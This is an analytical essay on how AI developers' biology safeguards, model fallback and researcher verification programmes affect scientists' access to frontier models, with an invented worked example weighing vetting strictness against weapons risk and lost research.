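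According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, in late August the company was offering academic and non-profit research groups plans that the head of a laboratory could share with the team. Any researcher could also apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. But biologists and chemists were still limited to Opus-class models, so more money for AI would not have given them Fable's help with their main work.

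Most of this loss doesn't show up in averages across all the sciences. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6. The two share the same underlying model, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. The 0.7-point gap is an average over the whole test, and a biologist whose work falls entirely within the blocked area could lose Fable's help with nearly all of it.

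That biologist loses the extra help Fable would give over Opus 5, and the same gap determines how much the fallback protects. If the two models are about equally useful in biology, researchers lose little, but the block does little to stop a weapons team. The larger Fable's advantage, the more protection the block offers and the more honest researchers lose. Anthropic therefore can't consistently describe the fallback as both a strong safeguard and a small inconvenience for professional biologists.

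Protein design is one field where the difference between tiers may be modest. On a 24-hour task to design proteins that attach to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent and Opus 5.5, without safeguards, scored 82.6. Opus 5.5 also beat Mythos 5.1, which was about two months old and scored 79.1. However, the public version of Opus 5.5 passes molecular design requests to Opus 5, so unvetted protein designers don't get Opus 5.5's help with this work.

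Fallback can also make research harder to reproduce. Suppose a scientist asks Fable to assess 200 genes, and 30 of the requests fall back to Opus 5. Differences between the assessments may then partly reflect differences between the models. The vendor IntuitionLabs (2026) advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and any fallback, and to repeat analyses that matter. This is sensible, but it takes time, and repeating the analysis on Fable won't help if the classifier blocks the same 30 requests.

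### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved life scientists access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work. Including Opus is useful because the public version of Opus 5.5 also blocks dual-use research.

The programme took several months to open up:

- **June 2026:** Anthropic planned to give selected biologists Mythos 5, but the US government interrupted access to the model soon after its launch. According to Cremieux's guest author, an export-control directive barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval.
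- **Late August:** Anthropic said it was setting up the life sciences programme in partnership with the US government and had enrolled its first participants.
- **September:** Mythos 5.1 came out. IntuitionLabs described the programme as invitation-only.
- **November:** Life scientists could apply for access to advanced capabilities, including Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security described the programme as recently expanded.

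Anthropic's page on Mythos 5.2 describes admitted applicants as vetted organisations and life scientists but doesn't list the selection criteria. A laboratory therefore can't tell from the page whether it is likely to qualify, or what it would need to change.

Some safeguards still apply to approved users. In June, Anthropic spoke of lifting the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected researchers, but it now describes a refined, more permissive set. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* also says the company designed Mythos 5.1's safeguards to support work in the life sciences. Anthropic probably means that approved researchers can do much of the dual-use work that Fable blocks but still can't get help with weapons. That would amount to removing the broad classifier and keeping something like the narrow one, though Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly.

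Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a drug company with unpublished compounds may be more concerned about the 30-day retention rule than the price. Anthropic is testing a system that runs the safety monitoring on data in the customer's own infrastructure, which would let a company use Mythos without Anthropic keeping its conversations. Until that system is available, the Mythos 5.2 page exempts only certain cybersecurity customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would not retain their data. It lists no exemption for life scientists.

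### OpenAI's programme and the UK route

OpenAI gives fuller access to institutions rather than individual scientists. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. They apply through their account representative, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, their governance and how they intend to use the model.

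Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas. The models still block help with weaponisation and other acute risks, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse. The company calls this a conservative approach and admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes both check who the user is, relax the rules on dual-use research and keep some restrictions. An approved Anthropic user can also move from Opus 5 to Mythos, a stronger model. OpenAI's page describes a less restricted version of its services and doesn't mention a separate, stronger model for biologists.

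OpenAI explains what it looks for in applicants more clearly than Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 page does, but its entry requirement is harder on small groups. Even if its work is safe, a four-person start-up or a laboratory in a poorer country may not have the service agreement and account representative that a university or drug company may already have.

Researchers in the UK may eventually have another route to access, which is planned through the UK AI Biosecurity Lab. If the lab lets outside scientists work under its supervision, small groups could rely on its security and biosafety staff instead of employing their own. This would also put many sensitive projects in one place, so the lab would need strong protection.

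### Small laboratories and the risk of a wrong admission

Vetting has an advantage over any classifier because it uses information that isn't in the conversation. A reviewer can confirm that a laboratory exists, look at its publications and ask who supervises the work. Vetting also happens once per applicant, so a company can spend hours on a decision that a classifier has to make in a fraction of a second.

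Dangerous applicants are rare, so most of the applicants that strict vetting rejects will be honest. In an invented example, 1,000 laboratories apply and one is a front for a weapons team. Moderate vetting has a 90 per cent chance of catching the front and wrongly rejects 20 per cent of the honest laboratories, or about 200. Stricter vetting has a 95 per cent chance of catching it but rejects half the honest laboratories, or about 500. The stricter vetting therefore halves the risk of admitting the front, from 10 to 5 per cent, but denies access to about 300 more honest laboratories.

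Whether strict vetting is worth it depends on how much the stronger model would help the weapons team. Suppose the team has a 2 per cent chance of success with Opus 5 and a 5 per cent chance with Mythos. Its overall chance is then 2.3 per cent under moderate vetting and 2.15 per cent under strict vetting. That reduction is small, but a pandemic could kill millions of people, and losing a month of research on one project usually does far less harm. However, 300 laboratories working for years might produce treatments that save a great many lives. Nobody has good enough figures to say whether the lower risk outweighs the lost research.

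Strict access rules probably burden small laboratories most, because they are less likely to have a security team, a biosafety officer or a lawyer to handle the application. Reviewers have good reason to check an applicant's security and oversight, since a stolen account could give an outsider the same access as its owner. But an institution's size is a poor substitute for checking these directly, because a large institution may have better controls but also has more staff who could misuse their access or lose a password.

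Nationality could have a similar effect. Anthropic is building its programme with the US government, and the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 in the summer were American. A careful laboratory in Kenya or Brazil might have to wait longer for access than a less careful one in Boston.

A company can grant partial access. It could start a small laboratory on an Opus model with fewer blocks, and add Mythos once the laboratory has shown that its security is good. Anthropic could do this within its existing programme, which covers both tiers. The laboratory might not lose much while it waited if it worked in a field such as protein design, where Opus 5.5 scored close to Mythos 5.2. A company could also limit access by field, so that a group studying enzymes gets help with proteins but not with virology.

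A developer could also offer the strong model inside a tool that does only one job. Anthropic already does this in cybersecurity. Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans code for weaknesses, without joining the verification programme for security teams. A biological equivalent might analyse data from a clinical trial without answering open-ended questions. Such a tool would suit routine work better than exploratory research, in which scientists often don't know what they will need to ask next.

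Anthropic also has a commercial interest in who gets access. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that the company has built a laboratory and said in June that it would do early-stage drug research in areas that traditional companies find financially unattractive. A spokesperson said the laboratory isn't specifically for drug discovery. Even so, some biologists applying for Mythos may be working on the same diseases as Anthropic. There is no evidence that the company favours its own projects, but applicants have to trust it not to. If it published its admission criteria and the number of laboratories it rejects, by size and country, outsiders could at least check whether it treats similar applicants alike.
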